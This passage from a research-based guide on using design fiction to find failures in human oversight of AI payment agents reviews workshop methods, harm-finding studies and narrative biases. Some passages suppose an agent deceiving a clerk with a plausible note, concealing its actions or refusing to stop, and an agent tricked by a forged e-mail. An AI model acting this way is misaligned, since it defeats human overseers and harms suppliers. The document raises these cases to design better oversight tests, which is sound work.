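| 30–35 | Clerks privately write down anything that puzzled them | To capture confusion before the group explains it away |
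| 35–55 | Back at their own screens, clerks see the agents pay a batch twice. The stop button asks for approval from a manager, played by the facilitator, who is slow to answer | The breach |
| 55–65 | Break | |
| 65–81 | Each clerk writes what happened next, then passes the page to a neighbour, who writes about the morning after | To bring out consequences and blame |
| 81–110 | Group discussion | To compare expectations |
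| 110–120 | Clerks fill in a private form, and the facilitator reveals the harmful items and anything staged | To hear what people wouldn't say aloud, and to end the pretence |

A few clerks are too small a sample to estimate a catch rate, but if all of them miss the harmful item, that is a reason to run a seeded-error trial.

General questions about control are nearly useless. One caravan visitor, asked whether they would like to control what AI does with their data, replied "Absolutely, yes", and it's hard to imagine anyone saying no. Questions about a particular moment give people less room for the approved answer:

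- What did you think would happen when you pressed stop?
- Who would you contact first, and would they pick up at that hour?
- What would you do if this happened every morning?
- What would you tell the person covering your holiday?
- Who would have to explain the late payments?
- When did you last stop something at work, and what happened to you afterwards?

The last question is the most valuable, because the answer describes a real event.

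### What to record

A full transcript is useful, but the few observations that matter most for oversight are hard to find in it, so an observer should note these four separately. The examples are invented.

| What to record | How to record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The first moment of confusion | The time, what was on the screen and the clerk's exact words | Minute 41: "So has it stopped or not?" |
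| Workarounds | Whatever the clerk does when the screen doesn't help, including things away from the screen | Refuses the payments one at a time instead of waiting for the manager |
| Who gets blamed | The first person named, and whether the private form gives the same answer | The clerk in discussion, the manager on the form |
| What nobody questions | Each item in the team's record of assumptions that no participant raised | Nobody asks who approves a stop when the manager is on leave |

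Real clerks will use the screen without an explanation, so the observer has to notice the first confusion as it happens. Once somebody explains the screen, everyone in the room may forget that it ever confused them.

Assumptions that nobody questions are the hardest to record because they don't appear in a transcript. Caravan visitors objected to many things but largely took constant data collection for granted. Silence about an assumption may mean that people find it reasonable, haven't noticed it or don't feel safe mentioning it. The private form helps with the last of these. Basoah and colleagues also invited participants to comment on the analysis, and the team could ask clerks to do the same before settling on an interpretation.

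The recordings should stay with the people running the session. A clerk may admit to releasing a hundred items without reading them, and if a manager obtains that recording for an appraisal, clerks will stop speaking frankly.

### Disclosure and labels

Crabtree and colleagues didn't tell visitors, during or after the experience, that people were operating the supposed AI. In the printed transcript, its voice claims to have compared a visitor's face with a health service database and found a medium to high risk of heart disease. The audience laughed and blamed a pizza, and a university ethics committee had approved the research, but the visitors still left without being told that the diagnosis was made up.

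*Does the search for plausibility lead to deception?* (Coulton, Lindley and Akmal, 2016) had earlier given the usual justification for hiding a human operator, which is that the risk is negligible and the researchers eventually reveal the trick. Coulton also co-wrote the caravan paper, which omitted the reveal.

The facilitator of an oversight session has more reason to say from the start that the story is fictional, because a clerk who takes the 2029 story for a company plan may conclude that eight colleagues are about to lose their jobs. The facilitator can still withhold which items are harmful and when the breach will come. Knowing that the world is invented needn't spoil the exercise, since the couple with the Hyperpipe had helped invent theirs and argued anyway.

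The format of an artefact affects whether people mistake it for something real when it circulates after the session. Coulton, Lindley and Akmal found that fictions mislead audiences most easily when they copy a familiar format. People are unlikely to mistake the bright fluorescent gadgets in the film *Uninvited Guests* for products. *Game of Drones* was labelled as fiction but looked like a research paper, and the automatic classifier at the library that holds it categorised it as work on robotics for government.

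The Audio Tooth Implant was an imagined phone receiver fitted inside a tooth. After one reporter lost interest on learning that it was only an idea, its designers told the next that it might be available within a year. *Time* magazine named it among the best inventions of 2002. The team behind an emotion-detecting phone attachment considered a fake Kickstarter page but rejected it as too close to intentional deception, according to The Next Web (2019).

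The web page *When Policy Writes Products* is a fiction that could mislead someone researching this subject. It looks like a magazine feature about AI companies using design fiction, and it attributes practices to Anthropic and OpenAI, with quotations from a named employee. The byline is a string of characters containing the date 2028, and the reading time includes a figure for AI agents in microseconds. The only disclosure is a note at the end about extrapolation and invented names, which also includes the claim that the piece "reports on emerging practices". The references below it include real subjects, which makes the rest more believable. A search engine could easily show a paragraph from the middle with none of these clues, so nobody should cite the page as evidence of what either company does.

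A team releasing an oversight prototype can avoid most of this by using invented company names and putting the word "fiction" in the page title, the file name and the opening line. The label on each screen should sit so close to the release and refuse buttons that no one can crop a screenshot to show the buttons without including the label.

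## Evidence that stories widen the range of failures people name

A two-hour session takes several clerks away from their work, so a company may reasonably ask whether a story brings out failures that people wouldn't have named anyway. The closest experiments come from healthcare and general software, and none used an oversight interface. They suggest that people name more harms, or more varied ones, when they are given concrete situations. It is much less clear whether those situations need to be presented as a story, or whether the additional harms are likely to happen.

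### Forty-five people and three kinds of preparation

In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to fill in part of a model card, a document that describes what an AI model is for and what might go wrong with it. Each person wrote at least two good and two bad uses of an AI health tool, such as one that watches a patient's face for signs of depression.

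The researchers randomly assigned 15 people to each of three groups. One group began writing after a short tutorial. Another first read one story in which the tool helped someone and one in which it did harm. The third encountered such stories in an online discussion between AI-generated experts, which participants could join. Two coders then sorted the harms people named into types, such as privacy violations, stereotyping and economic loss.

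| | No story | Story only | Story with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm named | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Shannon entropy, in bits | 2.329 | 2.927 | 3.701 |
| Equally common types with the same entropy | 5.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Length of session, in minutes | 30–45 | 40–50 | 45–55 |

The groups named similar numbers of harms, but the harms varied more in the groups with stories. Zhao and colleagues measured this variety with Shannon entropy, which reflects how hard it is to guess the type of a harm picked at random from a group's answers. The entropy is 0 bits if every answer is about privacy, 1 bit if the answers are spread evenly over two types, 2 bits for four types, and 3 bits for eight.

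When the spread is uneven, the formula is H = Σ p × log₂(1/p), where p is the share of answers in each type. In the group without a story, 20 of the 62 harms concerned damage to health or well-being, a share of 0.32, which contributes about 0.53 bits. The other six types bring the total to 2.329 bits.

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same spread of answers. That number was about 5 for the group without a story, 7.6 for those who read stories, and 13 for those who also had the discussion.

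The last figure depends heavily on rare answers. Seven types appeared only in the discussion group, and they accounted for 15 of its 68 harms. Without those 15, the group's equivalent falls from 13 types to about 8.3, which is still well above the 5 of the group without a story but only slightly above the 7.6 of the group that read without discussing. The evidence for using stories is therefore stronger than the evidence for adding a discussion.

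### Finding harms or repeating them

Participants may have written down harms they had just read about. Zhao and colleagues generated the stories by prompting a language model for situations involving stereotyped predictions, neglect of cultural context, privacy violations and missing consent. The group that only read stories mentioned stereotyping seven times, compared with twice in the group without a story.

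In one of the paper's story outlines, a Southeast Asian student hides suicidal thoughts behind a smile. The AI rates the student as low-risk, and the therapist trusts the rating and skips the suicide screening. Participants later said the stories drew their attention to "masking of feelings" and "the lack of cultural context". They may have learned something useful, but these problems were already part of the story they were given.

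Zhao and colleagues repeated the study with 150 participants simulated by a language model and found the same pattern, which they present as supporting evidence. But the pattern could be explained at least as well by the model repeating material it was given. The simulated discussion group received material in which experts debated cultural bias, and it then named cultural harms 34 times out of 193, while the other two simulated groups never named any.

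The experiment also can't isolate the effect of a story. Both story groups saw five extra tutorial slides on using stories to think about harm. The discussion group had the longest sessions, and its software offered "what if" prompts and questions about what could go wrong. Those questions might have widened the range of answers even without a story.

The measurement also has problems. The coders' agreement on harm types had a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four of the discussion group's 17 types were mentioned only once, so one coder's judgement could add or remove a type. The results table also makes this group's coverage look a little more complete than it was, because it includes only the 17 types the group named, out of 21 on the paper's full list.

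The reported significance tests add little evidence. The t-statistics for differences in entropy between the groups are as large as 686, which is implausible for 45 people. A likely explanation is that the tests treated thousands of computer-generated resamples as new observations, which would make almost any difference look significant.

Most participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers selected people with an interest in ethical AI or coursework in it. Accounts clerks might respond differently. Zhao and colleagues also note that they measured the breadth of answers, not whether the harms were correct, severe or possible to act on. Someone who names ten far-fetched failures scores higher than someone who names three likely ones.

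The therapist who trusts the low score is an overseer failing to catch an AI's mistake, but the list of harm types has no entry for that. This is the most frustrating gap for oversight, because the results would look the same whether readers noticed the failure or missed it. The nearest entry, loss of agency or control, mainly concerns patients, and mentions of it fell slightly, from seven without a story to six with a story and five with the discussion.

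### Naming more harms without help

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that deals better with the problem of repetition, although it didn't use stories. Farsight is a tool for people building applications on a language model. It shows them news reports about related AI incidents, along with AI-generated suggestions of who might use the application, who else it might affect and how it might harm them.

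Wang and colleagues recruited 42 people at Google. Each spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an e-mail summariser without help. They then used Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide while working on a classifier that detects abusive text. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

People who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms on the last task than on the first. Those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more, and those who had used the written guide named 0.14 fewer. The last task involved a different application, so participants couldn't simply copy what the tool had shown them, though some general harms would apply to almost any application.

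Before using Farsight, most participants started from technical faults, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterward, more of them started by asking who would use the application and for what. Participants said that imagining these uses was the hardest part of the exercise, and some struggled to put themselves "in someone's shoes". A story about a clerk's working day provides such details about users and their work.

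The written guide's poor results are informative because it was a substantial alternative to Farsight. It combined Microsoft's questions about who a technology might harm with a list of 20 categories of harm, and people had as much time with it as others had with Farsight. A list of categories may not help much if people can't picture the situation in which a harm would occur. But each group had only 14 people, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some of its users out.

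The Farsight researchers also tried to measure the quality of the harms, which Zhao and colleagues did not. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, scored how likely and how severe each harm was without knowing which aid the person had used. The average scores didn't change significantly. If the ratings are right, Farsight's users named two or three extra harms of the usual quality, which would justify the 25 minutes.

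However, the raters barely agreed with one another. Their average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, both close to chance. With scores this noisy, the study could easily have missed a fall in quality.

Farsight has no characters, plot or account of a working day, so its results challenge the case for design fiction. A team might get much of the benefit by reading a few real cases of invoice fraud and asking who else uses the payments screen. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) also combined real incidents with generated scenarios, and 21 participants appeared to consider a broader range of risks when using the system. Because the system showed incidents, scenarios and risk scores together, the result can't be credited to the scenarios alone.

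### One scenario, one set of risks

A much larger study shows how strongly the choice of situation shapes people's answers. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 people in the United States for their general opinions about generative AI, then gave each person one of 24 short scenarios involving an invented chatbot called Waso.

When asked generally about AI's impact, people who named a risk mostly mentioned job losses, environmental damage and a decline in creativity or critical thinking. The scenarios prompted a wider range of answers, including physical injury, financial loss and threats to civil liberties. For example, people who imagined asking Waso for a nut-free recipe for an allergic friend often mentioned bodily injury, while those who imagined using it to write a trivia quiz mentioned wasted time and the spread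 of false beliefs.

Li and colleagues conclude that people are aware of more risks than earlier surveys suggested. But the researchers chose the scenarios, and a scenario about a friend with a nut allergy largely determines the answer. Each person saw only one scenario, which means much of the variety in the answers came from having 24 scenarios. The questions also changed from asking for an opinion about AI in general to asking for the consequence of a particular failure.

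A team planning an oversight exercise should expect one story to bring out only the failures that could happen in the situation it describes. A story about a quiet Tuesday is unlikely to make anyone think of what could go wrong on the last day of the financial year. Four short stories about different days may bring out more failures than one long story, even a better-written one.

Participants rarely named some kinds of failure after reading the scenarios. Half of them read only what the user was doing and then had to say what might go wrong. About 28% of their answers described poor output and 27% described invented facts, both of which a chatbot's users see for themselves. Few people mentioned malicious use or failures that begin earlier, such as developers misusing data. Overseers may likewise readily describe bad alerts but overlook problems with the automated check that selects which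 alerts they see.

Li and colleagues also suspect that asking people to imagine themselves as the user made them less likely to think of users as a source of harm. Clerks who play clerks may have the same problem, finding it easier to predict the agents' mistakes than to predict what they themselves would approve without proper checking. Asking them what a colleague would do in the same situation might avoid this.

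### Telling people that the failure has happened

The other half of Li and colleagues' participants also read what went wrong, for instance that Waso's recipe included a cereal containing nuts. They named much the same consequences as people who had read only about the dinner, so describing the failure made little difference once people had a concrete situation in mind.

This finding is somewhat relevant to the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The technique draws on experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989 on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. A premortem needs only one invented sentence, such as "It is March 2029, and the agents have paid a fraudster £2 million."

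Li and colleagues' result doesn't count directly against the premortem, because their participants named the consequences of a failure, whereas people in a premortem look for its causes. Knowing for certain that something went wrong may help people find causes more than it helps them name consequences. An experiment on the premortem that counted only how many reasons people gave can't show that the reasons were right.

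A premortem is a sensible alternative to design fiction because it takes minutes to prepare. If a team names the same failures after ten minutes with a one-sentence prompt as it does with a prototype that took two weeks to build, the prototype's extra detail hasn't helped the team name failures. The team might still want the prototype to find out whether clerks notice the problem on screen.

### What developers leave out

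The value of a wider list depends partly on what people miss without help. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. The rest mentioned 37,401 risks, many of them copied from other cards.

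Rao and colleagues compared these with 967 risks from research frameworks and 869 recorded incidents, most of which came from news reports. The table gives each category's share of its source.

| Category | Developers' listed risks | Researchers' listed risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

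Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical limitations, which together made up about four-fifths of their list but half of the incidents. They paid much less attention to harms that depend on what people do with a model, such as using it for fraud. A story about people at work might correct this kind of omission.

Many model cards included warnings against using the model for important work without robust human oversight, but fewer than one in a hundred of the listed risks concerned people relying on the model too much or losing control to it. These developers recommended human oversight but wrote almost nothing about how it might fail.

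The 2% of incidents is not a reliable measure of how often oversight failed. A clerk who approves a wrong payment rarely makes the news, and the classifier might label a case that did reach the database as fraud or technical failure. A model's developer may also not know who will use it, so leaving out a tired clerk isn't always a failure of imagination. The team designing the payments screen does know that clerks will use it, and should consider that they may be tired.

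### What researchers use scenarios for

Experiments that test scenarios as a way to find failures are scarce partly because researchers usually have other aims. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers, published between January 2015 and January 2025, that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. They sorted the papers by main purpose:

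| Main purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Gathering people's needs and values | 22 |
| Helping marginalised groups imagine technological futures | 12 |
| Prompting ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipating threats and risks | 10 |
| Exploring reactions to new technologies | 5 |

Only the ten papers on threats and risks had the same main aim as an oversight exercise. One used a role-playing game to help software developers identify security threats, and another used "dark scenarios" to explore how augmented reality might deceive people. Four of the ten dealt with AI, and all four were published in 2024.

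In their review, Barnett and colleagues suggest that scenarios can reveal things that traditional methods cannot. They cite comments from papers on new technologies, such as one team's remark that the method had "expanded the horizons" of its earlier research. These comments come from researchers who chose the method, and the review doesn't measure how well scenarios work. Testing the claim would require giving another method the same task.

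The count of ten may also be too low for this subject. The review searched one digital library, using terms that included "speculative design" and "speculative fiction" but not "design fiction". It excluded short papers and work in progress, the format in which *Game of Drones* appeared. It also excluded seven papers that used speculative methods to improve particular features of an existing technology or prototype, which is close to what a test of an oversight screen would do.

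### No direct comparison with red-teaming

No published experiment appears to have used design fiction and red-teaming on the same oversight interface and compared the failures they find. Zhao and colleagues' study does not make this comparison, although they call their online discussion a "Red-Team Discussion Room". Participants talked about stories with simulated experts, but nobody attacked a system, and no group did red-teaming without stories.

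Indirect evidence suggests that people who work from concrete uses, users and incidents tend to name more harms, or more kinds of harm, than people who start with a blank page. In Farsight's case, the effect carried over to a new task. The same probably holds for accounts clerks, at least to some extent, so a story is a reasonable way to start a list of possible failures when none exists.

Much more evidence is needed to claim that design fiction finds oversight failures that red-teaming misses. The additional items would have to include ways an overseer fails, and some of those failures would have to turn out to be real. A red team with equal time and a brief that covers the overseer would also have to miss them. These experiments tested none of this. Their comparison groups had a blank page or a written guide, whereas a competent red team has experience of how systems fail.

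A company can act on the modest claim without waiting for better evidence, because working through a few short stories takes only an afternoon, and any failures they suggest can go to the red team or into a seeded-error trial. It would be a mistake to cancel the red team to make room for the stories. If the company uses both, each group should write down the failures it finds before seeing the other's list, so that the company can tell which method found which failures.

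## How storytelling distorts the findings

A company that compares failures found through stories with those found by its red team needs to know how storytelling skews the results. Writers put some kinds of failure into stories much more readily than others (narrative selection bias), and readers tend to think a failure is more likely because they have pictured it. These effects need separate treatment because a story can describe a common failure and still lead readers to overestimate its likelihood.

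### What a plot leaves out

A plot usually contains a crisis, someone who caused it, a moment when it could have gone differently, and an ending, and writers have practical reasons for including each. A crisis keeps people reading, and a culprit's motives are easier to dramatise than a staffing budget. A decisive moment fits into one scene, unlike two hundred mornings of slightly less careful checking. An ending assures readers that the events led to something.

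Many oversight failures are slow and dull, involve several people who each acted reasonably, and are never discovered. The tutors who gradually lost interest in reviewing an AI assistant would make a poor story. Failures that nobody notices are especially hard to write about, because readers normally learn of an error when a character discovers it. A writer who starts with an undetected wrong payment will therefore probably end up describing how it was detected, and a manager who reads the story may conclude that such errors eventually get caught.

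Sometimes the workshop instructions supply the plot. *Dancing with the Unexpected and Beyond* (Wu, Yu and An, 2022) describes a three-hour exercise in which Chinese university students wrote about work in 2040. Students entered a fictional setting, chose a goal or problem, described what their character did about it and developed the consequences. The researchers based this sequence on a common plot called "overcoming a monster" and encouraged students to include friction in the consequences. That suited a course meant to make students think critically about technology. If a team used the same worksheet for the payments screen, most of its stories would include a threat to overcome, and the team could mistake that threat for a finding about oversight when it came from the worksheet.

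The table gives a practical suggestion for countering each habit when writing. Nobody appears to have tested these suggestions on an oversight interface.

| What the plot needs | How it shows in an oversight exercise | What the writer can try |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis | A fraudster takes £2 million in a morning, and nobody writes about small duplicate payments | Describe an ordinary month and add up the losses at the end |
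| A culprit | A lazy clerk or a scheming agent explains everything | Make every character competent and keep the failure |
| A decisive moment | Everything turns on one click | Spread the failure over fifty decisions, none of which matters much alone |
| An ending | Someone finds the error and the company learns from it | Stop before anyone finds out, then ask what the records would show |

The most useful of these is probably a version that keeps the clerk, the screen and the workload but has no dramatic incident. At the food wholesaler, the clerk might follow the handover note and falsely give "duplicate" as the reason for a refusal. No money goes missing that day, but the team can ask what the records would look like after a year of this. Participants may find this version boring, so it works better as a single page than as an afternoon's performance.

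### The pull of HAL 9000

Writers also borrow from films. *Design (non) fiction* (Pilling, Lindley and colleagues, 2021) analyses HAL 9000 from *2001* as a diegetic prototype. The film's director, Stanley Kubrick, consulted scientists in universities and industry, and HAL combined abilities that researchers were already working on with the distant goal of a machine that thinks like a person. Pilling and colleagues argue that such images have left "AI" with two meanings, the imagined thinking machine and the products people use, and note that conversations with people outside the field often end up being about the thinking machine.

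Their sharp distinction between the two holds less well now, since a single agent can answer suppliers, update records and prepare payments rather than perform one narrow task. The film is still influential, though, as the HAL-like voice in Crabtree and colleagues' caravan shows.

HAL is a single machine with a calm voice and a motive, and the astronauts eventually know they are fighting it. A team with HAL in mind is likely to write about an agent that refuses to stop. Deliberate misconduct belongs on the list of failures, but this kind of story begins after the overseer knows something is wrong. It tests whether the clerk can stop the agent, but not whether the clerk would notice the problem. It also makes misconduct too easy to recognise. An agent trying to mislead the clerk would have no reason to sound sinister and could simply write "supplier confirmed the change by e-mail".

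A writer can reduce HAL's influence by removing the agent's name, voice and personality, then writing several versions of the story in which the same harmful action has different causes. In one version, a forged e-mail tricks the agent into changing Harrow Cold Storage's bank details. In a second, the agent confuses two suppliers, and in a third, it conceals what it is doing. If the clerk's screen looks identical in every version, the team has learned that the clerk can't tell an honest mistake from deception.

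In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the wider problem "good-story bias". He argued that films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are plausible, although their makers choose futures that entertain. Humanity dying out without warning would make a duller film than heroes defeating an army of robots, but that doesn't make it less probable. Bostrom's argument is not experimental evidence, but it explains how writers' preference for entertaining futures can bias what readers expect.

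### Irony and dystopia

Dörrenbächer and colleagues list negativity among the main criticisms of design fiction, and note that designers often use black humour, irony and parody to provoke discussion. They quote the design theorist Cameron Tonkinwise, who described what Anthony Dunne, Fiona Raby and their colleagues make real as "concerning at best and often just horrifying". Dunne and Raby are leading figures in speculative design, which is closely related to design fiction.

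Satire can ruin an oversight exercise by making the interface worse than any company would build. A screen whose only buttons were "Approve" and "Approve later" might be funny, but testing it would reveal little about the screen the wholesaler intends to use. Bleak stories also tend to leave out whatever would have prevented the failure, because a working safeguard would spoil the story.

One remedy is to write a version of the story in which oversight works. Dörrenbächer and colleagues began their workshop by asking participants to complete a sentence about why they felt positive in a sustainable society. They gave about 20 reasons before anyone discussed technology. Difficulties still emerged after this positive start. For example, the couple with the Hyperpipe ended up arguing.

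At the wholesaler, the writer could describe a morning when a criminal has asked for Harrow's payments to go to a new account, and the clerk refuses the change before 8:00. To make this believable, the writer has to decide how the clerk knew to refuse. The screen might need to show the old account number or evidence other than the agent's own note. The clerk might need a way to reach Harrow before its office opens at 9:00, and would have to be willing to take the phone call that follows a refusal. The company can then check which of these conditions for success its real system meets.

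A success story can also mislead. If the clerk succeeds only because the writer made the clerk unusually alert that morning, the story doesn't test the screen. A simple rule is that the clerk may succeed only by using features in the specification, and that the writer must mark anything added to the specification.

### Whose working day is it?

The choice of characters can hide as much as the choice of events. Wu and colleagues note that engineers, futurists and other experts usually get to describe technological futures, and that critics accuse these experts of reproducing existing power structures and offering too few alternatives. Scenarios always leave out some people's concerns. Barnett and colleagues quote an earlier scholar who described scenarios as "always selective and political", even when their makers try to be objective.

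In an oversight exercise, designers may write about someone whose job resembles their own. Their fictional overseer might be a permanent employee who works in a quiet office, reads alerts in their first language and can call a manager. The real overseer might work nights for an outsourcing firm, supervise agents for six companies and be paid a fixed sum per item. If the interface requires a typed reason for each refusal, that person earns less by refusing, because typing takes time they could spend on other items. A team that imagined only the permanent employee could miss this problem.

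The writer needs to change the conditions of the job, such as pay, hours, language and the authority to refuse, rather than just the character's name or nationality, and then see whether the story still makes sense. Having people who do such work help write the story is better still. Barnett and colleagues describe four levels of participation: consult, include, collaborate and own. Asking contractors to comment on a finished story is consultation. If they choose the failure and the ending, they come closer to owning the story, and they may choose a failure that the designers would not have considered.

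Design fiction also needs a version told from the point of view of the people affected by the overseer's decisions. If the story takes place entirely at the clerk's desk, holding a payment can seem like the safe choice. Another version might begin with the owner of a small supplier who can't find out why the money hasn't arrived, or whether any person has looked at the case.

### Stories written by language models

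If a team asks a language model for fifty stories to get more variety, the evidence suggests it will get fewer than fifty ideas. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4, now an old model, the opening of a very short Franz Kafka story in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

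Each continuation seems reasonable alone, so readers notice the repetition only after reading many of them. A team that asked for one story about a missed alert might therefore be impressed by an idea the model would have given almost anyone.

Newer models also tend to write stories that resemble one another's. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models, including leading ones from early 2026, with stories people had written on Reddit from the same prompts. Human judges read three stories at a time and decided which of two had a narrative closer to the third. When the third story came from one model and the other two came from a different model and a person, the judges picked the different model's story 91% of the time.

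Even when comparing against a story written by a person, judges usually found a model's story more similar to it than another person's story. That comparison involved only 11 sets of stories, but larger automated comparisons had similar results. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret this as models converging on an average story, which is fairly close to many human stories, while the human stories are far apart from one another. Showing the models earlier stories and asking for one as different as possible barely helped. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, also did little, except in one model at an early stage of training.

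Giving the model a different failure each time should at least change the events. It may not change the shape of the story. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, compared stories by human authors and five models across 10,272 prompts, and found consistent differences in structure:

| Feature | Stories by models | Stories by people |
|---|---|---|
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
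| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |

The human stories came from published books, so they set a higher standard than stories written by an accounts team would. Also, a language model assigned the features, although its answers agreed well with human checks on a sample.

The first row is the most worrying for oversight. If the clerk is the protagonist and the protagonist resolves the plot, the clerk will solve the problem. A model may therefore make oversight succeed too easily, whereas human designers may exaggerate its failures. An older comparison, *Experimental Narratives* (2023), found a similar optimism in GPT stories about love between humans and artificial humans. The stories were overwhelmingly positive about technology and rarely described such a relationship failing.

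Models may also narrow the range of lives that a team considers. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories from one model. Whatever the country, most of the stories had a protagonist in a small town who settled a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that models turn stories about non-citizens into heroic journeys that marginalise non-white and irregular migrants. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) raises the possibility that models adapt stories to a culture mainly through surface details. If so, a model asked to move the clerk from Leeds to Lagos might change the clerk's name and food but not the job.

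Several human authors are a better source of variety if they start from different failures and write before seeing one another's work or consulting a model. One could begin with a clerk who has stopped reading, another with a check that passes the wrong payments, and another with a refusal that never reaches the agents. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved individual stories but made them more alike.

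### Why details make a failure seem likelier

Even when the stories are varied and fair, readers have to judge how likely the failures are, and the details that make a story convincing can mislead them. Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. A clerk is therefore less likely to release a forged invoice because a manager complained last week than to release one for any reason. People often judge the more detailed version to be more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

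Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this with forecasts. They asked 245 Canadian students in 1982 to estimate the chance of certain events happening the following year, then put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some participants saw only an outcome, while others saw the same outcome with a possible cause. The table shows the geometric means of their estimates.

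| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Both the students who judged the flood and the conference participants who judged the diplomatic crisis rated the more detailed scenario as more likely, so professional experience did not prevent the error. Adding an invasion to the crisis scenario more than tripled the estimated probability, although the extra event could only make the combination less likely.

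Adding a motive also makes an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. For one group, the conclusions included that he had killed an employee. For another, that conclusion included a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, and students ranked it higher on average. Design fiction relies on such motives and causes. Adding the manager's complaint makes the story more useful for finding out why a clerk might fail, but it probably also makes the failure seem more likely than it is.

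Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce errors, so the results show how to make such errors rarer, but not how often people make them in ordinary planning. When the researchers asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the combination. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men, only 25% did. The share fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

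A writer can use the same technique in a note attached to each story, asking on how many mornings out of 100 a bank change reaches the clerk, on how many the clerk is running late, and on how many both happen. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, suggests a cruder check in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

### Six likely steps

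A longer story makes the problem worse. In this invented example, each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|
| During the year, a criminal takes over a supplier's e-mail account and asks for payment to a new bank account | 80% |
| The agent accepts the change | 64% |
| The automated check holds the payment for the clerk | 51% |
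| The clerk, short of time, releases it unread | 41% |
| The supplier doesn't ask about the money for a month | 33% |
| The bank can't recover it | 26% |

If a story has six steps and each has an 80% chance of happening, the whole story has only about a one-in-four chance of coming true (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If each step had a 60% chance, the result would be under 5%. Readers overestimate the chance because they read the steps one at a time and ask whether each follows from the last. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher probability then raises their estimate for the whole.

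They also point out the opposite error of underrating an outcome that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. Suppose there are ten dull ways for the wholesaler to lose a similar sum, such as a mistyped account number or a contract entered twice. If each has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That makes a loss from one of these causes more likely than the fraud, even though none of them merits a story on its own.

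Part of a story can deserve attention even when the figure for the whole story is low. The 26% applies to one exact sequence of events, but a clerk who releases items unread could cause harm in many others. The team should consider that step apart from the plot and ask how often it would happen on any given morning.

### When imagining is enough

A story may make an outcome seem more likely without giving a cause or a chain of events. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought that result more likely than the other students did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation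 to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record were no different. In both experiments, asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

Carroll attributed the effect to availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily. Derek Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), proposed instead that people temporarily assume something is true in order to imagine or explain it. While they do so, they look for evidence that fits and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour, so they neglect the alternatives.

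On Koehler's account, a design fiction session is almost ideal for creating false confidence. The clerks spend two hours imagining that the agents have already paid a batch twice. If someone then asks whether this could really happen, the clerks can easily think of reasons why it could, but they haven't looked for reasons why it might not.

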